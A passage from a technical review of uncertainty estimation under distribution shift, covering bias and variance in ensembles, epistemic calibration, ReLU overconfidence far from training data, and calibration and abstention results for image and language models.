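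$$\frac{1000}{1010^2} + \frac{0.1}{10.1^2} \approx 0.002,$$

compared with about 10 for least squares. The standard deviation is 0.04.

If the true slope for wetness is 2, however, the ridge estimate averages 0.02, so the prediction on the wet road is too low by about 2, which is about 45 times the standard deviation. As with least squares, testing on held-out data from the dry roads would not reveal the mistake.

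The penalty may still be a good choice, because it reduces the expected squared error of the prediction on the wet road from about 10 to about 4. But it also reduces the estimated variance by a factor of 5,000, so the ridge model is far more overconfident than the least-squares model.

A Bayesian calculation gives a less extreme answer. Ridge regression is equivalent to giving each slope a normal prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/\lambda = 0.1$. The posterior standard deviation at (1, 1) is then 0.32, and the error of 2 is still more than six times as large. Since the dry roads contain almost no information about wetness, nearly all of the 0.32 comes from the prior, under which a slope of 2 was almost impossible.

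### Noise, bias and variance

The expected squared error at any input splits into three parts. As before, $g(x)$ is the true function, $\varepsilon$ is the noise in a new outcome, and $\hat f(x)$ is the prediction of one trained model. Let $\bar f(x)$ be the average prediction over training samples and random seeds. Then

$$y - \hat f = \varepsilon + (g - \bar f) + (\bar f - \hat f).$$

Squaring this and averaging leaves only the squares of the three terms. The cross products vanish because the new noise has mean zero and is independent of the training run, and because $\hat f$ averages to $\bar f$. The result is

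$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\bar f - g)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

For the car on the wet road, ignoring the 1% by which the penalty shrinks the slope for speed, the parts are:

| | Least squares | Ridge, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 | 1 |
| Squared bias | 0 | 3.9 |
| Variance | 10 | 0.002 |
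| Expected squared error | 11 | 4.9 |

The spread of retrained models' predictions shows only the variance. At a given input, the prediction of model $m$ differs from the truth by $b + \delta_m$, where $b$ is the bias that all the models share and $\delta_m$ is the model's own deviation. Two models' predictions therefore differ by $\delta_1 - \delta_2$, which does not depend on $b$, so the spread can be small even when $b$ is large. Averaging more models shrinks the contribution of the $\delta$s but leaves $b$ unchanged. Measuring $b$ requires correct outcomes for the inputs being predicted, and developers often lack these for conditions missing from their training data.

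In *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, Gallant and Wilson (2026) trained ten copies of a recurrent neural network, differing only in random seed, to predict daily river flow from weather data in 269 catchments in western Canada. They trained the copies on data from 1980 to 2005 and tested them on data from 2013 to 2022. They divided the standard deviation of the errors by the spread between copies, with a correction for the small number of copies. The ratio was about 2 at ordinary flows, about 10 for flows above the 99th percentile of a river's training record, and 18 for the 603 daily flows that exceeded the training maximum.

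Bias explains only part of this. Noise adds to the errors but not to the spread, so the ratio would exceed 1 even for an unbiased model. Measurements of extreme floods are also less reliable, although Gallant and Wilson argue that typical measurement errors of 10% to 20% could not produce such a steep rise. Selecting days by observed flow also favours those that the model underpredicted, but when the researchers grouped days by predicted flow instead, the ratio still rose from 2.1 in the lowest tenth to 4.3 in the highest.

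The spread was much better at ranking errors than at measuring their size. Discarding the 10% of predictions with the largest spread reduced the root mean squared error by 71%. But discarding the 10% with the highest predicted flow reduced it by 65%, so the spread may rank errors well mostly because larger flows have larger errors. Multiplying the spread by a constant would not correct its size, because the error grew faster than the spread.

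### Networks that mistake their own error for noise

When a network predicts the noise variance along with the mean, its estimate of the variance includes its own error. Suppose that at some input the network predicts the mean $m$ and the variance $v$. Training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution. Averaged over the possible outcomes at that input, and without a constant, this is

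$$L(v) = \tfrac12\log v + \frac{A}{2v}, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-m)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (g-m)^2.$$

The derivative with respect to $v$ is $\frac{1}{2v} - \frac{A}{2v^2}$, which is zero when $v = A$. The best variance for the network to predict is therefore

$$v = \sigma^2 + (g-m)^2.$$

If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the predicted mean is off by 0.5, the network learns a variance of $0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26$, about 96% of which comes from the error in the mean.

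The total of 0.26 is the correct expected squared error at that input, so the network isn't overconfident there. But a user who takes all of it for noise would conclude that neither more data nor a better model could help, when they could remove up to 0.25 of that error. Retraining might not correct this impression, because if ten networks share the same error of 0.5, their means barely differ and the estimated epistemic uncertainty is close to zero.

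After a shift, the total can be wrong too, because the derivation assumes that the network has been trained on outcomes at the given input. If the mean is off by 3 at night, the expected squared error is 9.01, but training on daytime data doesn't teach the network to predict that variance at night. It could output 0.26 again, or any other value its weights happen to produce.

### Are estimates of epistemic uncertainty incomplete?

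Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) build a general criticism on these points in a position paper, *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*. They count bias as epistemic uncertainty because a better model or better data could reduce it. Some of the bias is approximation error, which arises when no model of the chosen type matches the truth. The rest comes from limited data and from regularisation, techniques such as weight decay and early stopping that restrict what a model learns. The researchers consider this second part more important for large neural networks, because these can approximate almost any function. Methods that estimate uncertainty from a distribution over models cannot include either part, because they have no access to the truth.

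The second half of their argument is that most methods also miss some of the variance. Prediction variance has two sources:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{D,s}(\hat f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_s(\hat f\mid D)\big]}_{\text{seeds}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_s[\hat f\mid D]\big)}_{\text{training samples}}.$$

A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately, usually on the same data with different seeds. In that case, the spread of their predictions reflects only the first term, as *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also notes.

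Jiménez and colleagues illustrate both halves with a synthetic regression in which the truth is known:

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) = x^4, \qquad 0 \le x \le 1.$$

Between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.4$, the function oscillates more than seven times with almost no noise. Only about 18% of the training inputs fall in this region. For larger $x$, the function is smooth and the noise is much larger. An ideal method would give high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

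A deep ensemble of ten networks got the left side wrong. The networks failed to follow the oscillations, attributed the resulting errors to noise, and agreed closely with one another, so the ensemble reported too much aleatoric uncertainty and too little epistemic uncertainty. For comparison, the researchers trained 200 networks, using ten seeds on each of 20 fresh training samples, to measure the full prediction variance. These are averages over all test inputs:

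| | 100 training examples | 500 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within the deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Variance across samples and seeds | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Mean deviation of the ensemble from the true function | 0.147 | 0.100 |

With 500 examples, the ensemble's standard deviation was about 0.06, while its predictions were off by 0.10. More data reduced the average error, but on the left the networks became more confident while their predictions were still wrong.

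The ensemble captured only a sixth of the full variance with 100 examples and a third with 500. Using a single training sample probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because seeds contributed more to the variance than training samples did at almost every input. Differences in how long the networks trained may explain some of it.

The gap was smaller on real data. The researchers divided 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 subsets and trained five networks on each to predict trip duration. The average variance across all 500 networks was 0.0129, of which seeds accounted for 0.0096. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips had a variance of 0.0083. Its average noise estimate was almost identical to the researchers' reference value, but that value came from networks trained on the full dataset, so it would include any error those networks made.

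Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. However, some methods can overestimate this uncertainty. In the synthetic experiment with 100 examples, two approximate Bayesian methods gave average variances of 2.1 and 4.2, compared with 0.041 for the full variance.

### Epistemic calibration

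Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, replies that estimates of epistemic uncertainty can be trustworthy locally, even if no method can capture bias in general. The condition is *epistemic calibration*, which Hoarau defines for binary classifiers. A collection of models is epistemically calibrated if, in every group of inputs that receive the same set of predicted probabilities from the models, the share of positive outcomes equals the average of those probabilities.

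Suppose three models predict 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for every input in a group. The average is 0.8 and the variance is 0.0067. If the share of positive outcomes is $r$, the models' mean squared deviation from it is

$$(r - 0.8)^2 + 0.0067.$$

The variance equals this deviation exactly when $r = 0.8$. In a calibrated group, the spread of the models therefore accurately measures how far individual models are from the observed frequency.

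This is compatible with the criticism by Jiménez and colleagues because Hoarau defines error differently. Jiménez and colleagues compare predictions with the true probability at each input, whereas Hoarau compares them with the average outcome over a group. Suppose the average prediction is 0.8 for every input in a group, and the true probability is 1 for half the inputs and 0.6 for the other half. The group is calibrated because its true probabilities also average 0.8, but the average prediction is off by 0.2 for every input.

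Hoarau also proves that in an epistemically calibrated collection, the spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the average prediction. If two inputs both have an average prediction of 0.8, they are equally likely to be positive, even if the models agree closely on one and disagree widely on the other. So when a collection meets the condition perfectly, disagreement doesn't help identify mistakes among predictions with the same average.

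The condition can easily fail after a shift. Suppose the inputs with a true probability of 1 stop occurring in deployment, which is pure covariate shift. The models still predict 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, but the share of positive outcomes falls to 0.6. The mean squared deviation rises to $0.04 + 0.0067 = 0.0467$, seven times the reported variance, and this rise can't be detected from the predictions for this group.

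Checking the condition again requires a fair number of labelled examples from deployment. Hoarau's measure sorts examples into bins by the predictions of all the models together. In a test with 10,000 labelled examples, it worked best with around 200 bins, or about 50 examples per bin. With 50 examples, an estimate of a true frequency of 0.8 has a sampling error of nearly 0.06. The square of that error is about half the variance of 0.0067 in the example above. Anyone with that many deployment labels could also measure the models' error directly.

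Hoarau's experiments suggest that epistemic calibration depends on having a suitable model, though none of them test a change between calibration and deployment. Bayesian logistic regression, which separates classes with a straight boundary, was almost perfectly calibrated on two overlapping clouds of points that suited it. On CIFAR-10 images, it was the second worst calibrated of the methods designed to express uncertainty as a spread of predictions.

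### Confidence far from the training data

For a single classifier, the usual measure of uncertainty is confidence. In ReLU networks, a common type, confidence can increase with distance from the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf prove that this happens in almost every direction.

A *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers therefore computes a function made of flat pieces. It divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with straight boundaries, and inside each region every output is a linear function of the input. The rest of the proof follows an input $\alpha x$ outward from the origin as $\alpha$ grows:

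1. The regions are convex, so a straight path cannot return to a region after leaving it. As there are finitely many regions, the path eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. In that last region, the score for each class, called its *logit*, changes linearly with $\alpha$. Unless two classes tie for the fastest growth, one logit pulls ahead of all the others by an ever larger amount.
3. The classifier converts logits into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. As the gap grows without limit, the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

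For example, suppose the gap between two classes is $0.8x$ for positive $x$, and the training inputs lie between −3 and 3. The confidence is $1/(1+e^{-0.8x})$:

| Input $x$ | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.9999999 |

The classifier is most certain where it has no data, whereas in linear regression the variance of a least-squares prediction increases with distance from the centre of the data. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant, doesn't remove this overconfidence far from the data. With a constant of 4, the confidence at $x = 20$ falls to 0.98 but still approaches 1 further out, and the confidence at $x = 1$ falls to 0.55.

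Combining several ReLU networks does not remove the effect either. According to *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), the usual uncertainty measures for the combined networks also converge to fixed values far from the data. If all the networks settle on the same class, their disagreement vanishes. If seven of ten settle on one class and three on another, the average probability of the first class stays near 0.7 as the input moves farther away.

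#### Limits of the theorem

The result applies only to networks with ReLUs or similar piecewise-linear units. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate the scope of results like this one. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored examples, behave differently, assigning nearly equal probability to every class when an input is far from the data.

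The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, while the pixel values of an image lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the resulting images had pixel values above 1. When the researchers set those values back to 1, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still received a confidence above 95%. The experiment shows that high confidence on meaningless inputs is possible within the valid pixel range, but the theorem does not guarantee it. These images were also unusual, because about 96% of the pixel values in uniform noise end up at the maximum after multiplication by 28.

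Confidence did fall on less extreme inputs. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.83 on noise and 0.80 on house numbers. The last two values are still far too high for inputs that belong to none of the network's classes, but they are not close to 1. The theorem does not directly explain confident mistakes at night, because darkness makes pixel values smaller.

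*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) proves that ordinary ReLU classifiers become overconfident when the date of the prediction is far beyond the training data. Its models estimate the stage of the disease from brain scans, the patient's history and the date of the prediction. The training scans come from 2005 to 2008 and the long-term tests from 2016 to 2025. A Bayesian treatment of the last layer substantially improved the long-term predictions, although only 103 observations were available to test them.

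### Errors shared by different language models

We might expect retrained copies of one network to share errors, since they have the same architecture and usually the same data. Models from different developers can also share errors. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) studied six language models from four families that simulated survey respondents. Researchers use such simulations to predict a population's answers before paying for a real survey. Each model answered 60 questions repeatedly as a randomly chosen person from each of 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared how often it chose each answer with existing survey results.

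About 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six, and about two thirds of this common part was also the same in every country. For example, the models might all overstate support for an option by 15 percentage points in both France and Japan. Disagreement between the models does not reflect such an error, but the error cancels out when a researcher calculates the difference between the two countries.

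If this is right, disagreement should be a better warning sign for differences between countries than for single countries. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as invalid if it was clearly off by more than 10 percentage points. In pairs of one invalid and one valid estimate, the invalid one had the greater disagreement 71% of the time for single countries and 87% of the time for differences. Chance would give 50%.

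Correcting the shared error gave more direct evidence. Zerhoudi used data from seven countries to estimate this error for each answer, then subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The mean absolute error fell from 0.194 to 0.129, but disagreement between the models did not change, because every model received the same correction. Corrections taken from unrelated questions made the predictions worse, with a median error of 0.246. The method works only if people in other countries have already answered the same question, so it would not help with an entirely new survey.

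Even for differences between countries, low disagreement was weak evidence of accuracy. Of the estimates Zerhoudi could classify, 63.7% were invalid. Setting aside the 20% of estimates with the greatest disagreement reduced this share to 54.8%. Nearly half of all the differences were too uncertain to classify.

Asking one model repeatedly was no substitute for asking several. For five of the six models, the variation between a model's own answers predicted its invalid differences only slightly better than chance. On questions with ordered answers, the most consistent model, gemma4-31b, had a standard deviation of 0.014 and the largest error, 0.679 on a scale about four units long. The least consistent, mistral-small, had a standard deviation of 0.161 and the smallest error, 0.540. More answers from each model would make its average more precise but no closer to people's answers.

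## How much do calibration and abstention degrade under shift?

### The 2019 benchmark

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on data increasingly far from the training distribution. For images, they applied 16 types of corruption, each at five strengths, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. For text, they trained a network to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics and then gave it posts on ten other topics. For advertising, they trained a network to predict clicks and then replaced a growing share of its categorical inputs with random values.

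The researchers used an ordinary network as the baseline. They tested temperature scaling, which adjusts the confidence after training, and dropout left on during testing, so that repeated predictions differ. They also tested ensembles of ten networks and several approximations to Bayesian inference.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the shift grew. The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error (ECE) across all the shifted versions of each dataset.

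| Data | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
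| Advertising | Ordinary network | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Advertising | Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Advertising | Ensemble | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

In the worst quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, the ordinary network's confidence was off by at least 29 percentage points on average. Ensembles degraded least on the images, probably because averaging the predictions of networks that disagree lowers confidence.

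In a blog post about the benchmark, two of its researchers, Jasper Snoek and Zachary Nado, wrote that temperature scaling "often made things worse" on shifted data. In the table, it did so only on the advertising data. On the images, temperature scaling reduced the error at every quartile, but the error under strong shift was still large.

Setting a high confidence threshold did not guarantee accuracy either. In another test, classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria received DNA sequences from those classes mixed with sequences from 60 others. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, even the best method got less than 65% right. The test is demanding because any prediction for a sequence from an unfamiliar class counts as an error.

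### Why temperature scaling works before a shift and fails after it

*Temperature scaling* divides all of a classifier's logits $z_k$ by one number $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. The predicted class stays the same. The developer chooses the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood on held-out labelled examples. Setting the derivative with respect to $1/T$ to zero gives the condition

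$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N z_{i,y_i} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_k p_{i,k}\,z_{i,k},$$

where $y_i$ is the correct class of example $i$. The correct class's logit must, on average, equal the average logit weighted by the model's own probabilities. If a two-class model has the same gap between its logits on every input, this simply means that the confidence equals the accuracy on the held-out data.

A shift changes the accuracy but not $T$. Suppose two such models, one overconfident before scaling and the other underconfident, are both right on 88% of held-out examples, and a shift reduces this to 60%.

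| | Overconfident model | Underconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between logits | 4 | 1.1 |
| Confidence before scaling | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Best temperature on held-out data | 2 | 0.55 |
| Confidence after scaling | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Calibration error after the shift, without scaling | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error after the shift, with scaling | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Temperature scaling makes both models perfectly calibrated before the shift and leaves both with a calibration error of 0.28 after it. Scaling still improves the overconfident model's calibration under shift, as it did on the corrupted images in 2019. In the underconfident model, it removes underconfidence that would have offset part of the overconfidence caused by the shift. The overconfident model would need a temperature of about 10 to be calibrated after the shift, but a developer can't calculate that temperature without knowing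 the new accuracy.

The calibration error that remains after temperature scaling depends heavily on the shift. In *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023), a temperature-scaled classifier had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.0% on familiar data and between 1.8% and 42.5% on six shifted test sets.

### Overconfidence and lost ranking

Confidence can fail in two ways that ECE does not distinguish. Suppose two many-class classifiers each classify 1,000 inputs after a shift and get 600 right. Each assigns a confidence of 0.99 to half the inputs and 0.90 to the rest.

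| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right at confidence 0.99 | 480 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Right at confidence 0.90 | 120 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| ECE | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Accuracy on the more confident half | 96% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The last row shows *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a common measure of ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

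Both classifiers are overconfident by the same amount, and a threshold of 0.8 chosen before the shift would accept every answer from either one. With some labelled examples from after the shift, a developer could recalibrate A by changing its confidence of 0.99 to 0.96 and 0.90 to 0.24, and the old threshold would work again. The same procedure changes both of B's values to 0.60. B would then be calibrated, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

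Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, turned this distinction into a way of measuring selective prediction. *Coverage* $c$ is the share of inputs that a model answers. If a model with overall accuracy $a$ ranked all its right answers above all its wrong ones, the accuracy of the answers it gave would be

$$\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(a,c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a,\\ a/c & \text{if } c > a.\end{cases}$$

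The *selective classification gap* is this ideal accuracy minus the model's actual accuracy at the same coverage. At 50% coverage, the gap is 4 points for A and 40 points for B.

Any rescaling that preserves the order of the confidences leaves the gap unchanged, because at a given coverage the model still answers the same inputs. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes. Suppose a ten-class model's leading class is 5 logits ahead of each of the other nine on one input. On another input, the leading class is 2.5 logits ahead of one class and far ahead of the rest. At $T=1$ the confidences are 0.94 and 0.92, but at $T=2$ they are 0.58 and 0.78. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration in three types of network but left the gap nearly the same. Averaging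 five networks reduced the gap most, because it can reorder predictions.

They also tested selective prediction under shift, using corrupted CIFAR-10 images and tumour-detection slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Accuracy at a given coverage fell further below the ideal as the corruption got stronger, and the change of hospital also contributed to the gap. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs under shift.

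However, the gap can widen even when the ranking gets no worse. Suppose a threshold lets through 80% of a model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If 90% of all the model's answers are right, 97% of those let through are right. If the model's accuracy drops to 60%, only 86% are. The gap grows from 3 points to 14, although the threshold separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

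### Satellite images under cloud, blur and noise

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report enough results to check how much of the decline comes from lost ranking. They trained only a simple classifier on top of each of 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight are *geospatial foundation models*, pretrained on satellite or aerial images for use in many tasks. Seven learned from ordinary photographs, and one baseline uses random filters. The researchers added synthetic cloud, motion blur or sensor noise, at five severities, to the test images of four classification datasets.

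| Test images | Mean accuracy, all encoders | ECE, geospatial models | ECE, models trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

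Nearly all of this error is overconfidence. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, since cloud covers the whole image at the highest severity, but a classifier should have low confidence when the ground is hidden.

The researchers also let each classifier abstain on the 10% of images where it was least confident. The accuracy gained by abstaining shrank towards zero as the corruption got stronger. It fell slightly below zero for the random filters under cloud and for three geospatial models under sensor noise, which means the classifier was more accurate on the images it discarded than on the ones it kept.

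Part of this decline occurs because lower accuracy limits the possible gain. When accuracy $a$ is below 0.9, discarding a tenth of the images can raise it to at most $a/0.9$, a gain of $a/9$. Even a perfect ranking could add only about 9 points to an accuracy of 84%, about 4 points to 34% and less than 2 points to 15%. Under heavy cloud, a gain close to zero is therefore not strong evidence of a bad ranking, though a negative gain does show that the ranking failed at that threshold.

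Lehmann and colleagues also used a more informative measure. They averaged the error rate of the accepted predictions over all levels of coverage and subtracted what a perfect ranking would have achieved. This excess was 0.038 on clean images, 0.187 at cloud severity 3 and 0.201 at severity 5. A random ranking would give $-a\ln a$, where $a$ is accuracy, or about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 at the mean accuracies in the table. The excess was roughly a quarter of the random level on clean images, half at severity 3 and 70% at severity 5. These shares are approximate because they use averages over encoders and datasets. They suggest that cloud made the ranking much worse, though still better than random.

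Temperature scaling with 400 clean images did not improve average calibration at cloud severity 3. Average ECE rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for the geospatial models and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the models trained on photographs. Scaling had opposite effects on different encoders, lowering ECE by 0.066 for Prithvi-v2-300 and raising it by 0.069 for Swin-Tiny. This would be expected if some of the classifiers are overconfident on clean images and others are underconfident.

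The researchers also replaced the simple classifier with a *Gaussian process*, a Bayesian model that gives a distribution over functions. This roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

Choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clean images would not have helped much under shift either. Lehmann and colleagues compared the encoders' rankings before and after the shift using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Between clean images and cloud severity 3, $\tau$ was 0.39 for accuracy and only 0.07 for ECE. These values are imprecise because they come from 16 encoders, but agreement weakened as severity rose under all three kinds of corruption.

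The study does not establish why the geospatial models became more overconfident. Their internal representations changed less when the images were corrupted, which may have kept their confidence high. But one of them, Panopticon, also had stable representations and made the fewest confident errors of this kind. The two groups of models also differ in architecture and size. The researchers never fine-tuned the encoders, so the results may not apply to fully fine-tuned models.

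### Shifts that occurred naturally

Real shifts are often less uniform than synthetic corruptions, whose strength is easy to vary. In *Shifts* (2021), Malinin, Band and colleagues trained decision-tree models on real weather data from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April, then tested them on snowy and polar climates between May and July. Accuracy at predicting the type of precipitation fell from 66.7% on held-out data from the training climates and months to 44.5% on the shifted data. Always guessing the most common type would have scored 37.9% and 30.0%, respectively.

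One test of the uncertainty estimates simulated an expert who corrects the most uncertain predictions first. The score was the remaining error rate, averaged over every share of predictions corrected, from none to all. On a roughly even mix of familiar and shifted data, a single model scored 0.180. Its error rate before any correction was 44.5%, so correcting predictions in random order would have scored 0.223, and correcting all the wrong ones first would have scored 0.099. Ranking predictions by the model's uncertainty therefore achieved about a third of the possible improvement over random order. The published score covers the mixed data, so it does not show how much worse the ranking was on the shifted data alone.

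*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) studied a wider range of natural shifts, using 420 image classifiers trained on eight tasks. The shifts included changes in the scanner used for mammograms, the staining of tissue slides and the location of wildlife photographs.

For single models, they found that the most reliable remedy was to add unrelated images to the calibration data. They used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images. This improved calibration under shift even for medical images, which look nothing like the textures. Plain temperature scaling with these extra images did at least as well as a method designed for shift.

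The extra images presumably work by raising the temperature, since the classifier has no correct class to assign to a texture. If so, the method lowers confidence generally, without measuring the actual shift. That would also explain why, on five of the eight tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues saw better calibration under shift come with worse calibration on familiar data. They measured ECE and Brier scores, not abstention, so their results do not show whether confidence got any better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

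### Newer and larger vision models

In the 2019 benchmark, networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong shift. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that calibration under shift improved with model size, and that the best image models of the time were better calibrated than older ones.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from general-purpose foundation models were consistently better calibrated under natural shift than classifiers trained from scratch. In a further experiment, this advantage seemed to come from pretraining rather than from the number of parameters. The fine-tuned models still benefited from calibration with unrelated images.

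Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that some newer models look well calibrated under shift because their initial underconfidence offsets the fall in accuracy. They compared ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA with three older models. On ordinary ImageNet images, the newer models were underconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). Under shift, the newer models' accuracy fell by more than their confidence, bringing the two closer together. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of images collected by the original procedure, the ECE of the newer models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

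Temperature scaling had the effect described above for an underconfident model. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary images from 0.094 to 0.016. But on strongly corrupted images, it made EVA's calibration worse than it was without scaling, by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. The older ResNet and Vision Transformer still benefited from calibration on both natural test sets, though less on the harder one.

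The advantage of the newer models also depended on the type of image. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT to classify skin lesions and then corrupted the images, calibration error rose along with classification error, as in older models. ConvNeXt still had the lowest calibration error of the four models tested. The researchers attribute the newer models' unusual robustness on ImageNet to pretraining on vast numbers of similar images. Hospitals therefore can't count on that advantage for images unlike those on the web.

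### Language models on new topics and tasks

Language models can be overconfident even without any obvious shift. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, although reasoning models give more nuanced estimates.

Abstention can also work poorly among answers that a model gives with very high confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 from Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. About 74% of these answers were correct. Discarding the least confident fifth raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points for Mistral and 5.5 for Qwen, whereas a perfect ranking would have raised it by more than 18.

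A change of topic can worsen both a model's calibration and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested EF-8B, a language model that forecasts news events and states a probability that its answer is correct. On questions like those in its training data, the stated probability had an AUROC of about 0.76 and an ECE of 0.093, and answers with a stated probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time. On questions from Al Jazeera, the AUROC fell to 0.587, not far above the chance level of 0.5. On questions from Sky Sports, the ECE rose to 0.178.

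A probe that read the model's internal activations was better calibrated than the stated probabilities on both new sources, with an ECE of 0.064 on Sky Sports. The activations therefore contained information about correctness that the stated probabilities did not reflect. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that such probes carried over reasonably well to new datasets within a domain, but not consistently between domains such as factual knowledge and mathematics.

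In other cases, confidence scores still rank answers fairly well after a shift, but their scale is wrong. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) tested several confidence estimates on a shift from mathematics to factual questions. *Self-consistency*, which measures how often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, still had an AUROC of 0.739, but its ECE rose to 0.322. Rescaling could help here if labelled examples of the new questions were available.

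If those aren't available, a developer can try labels from a different set of questions. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) learned a correction on one question-answering dataset and applied it to another. On average, this reduced the ECE by 13.9 points but raised the AUROC by only 0.2 points, so confidence matched accuracy more closely but was barely better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The correction worked less well when the two datasets were less similar.

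The direction of transfer also matters. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections learned on school mathematics problems improved calibration on a harder version of the problems, but corrections learned on the harder version generally worsened calibration on the original. One explanation is that models are overconfident on both sets, but much more so on the harder one. A correction learned on the original problems would then be too small for the harder ones but still help, while one learned on the harder problems would lower confidence too far on the original ones.

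Calibration can vary widely when the tasks are very different. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) transferred confidence estimates for language-model agents between eight tasks, including expert-level science questions, mathematics and simple factual questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.06 to 0.74, depending on the pair of tasks.

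## Why do robots expose the problem?

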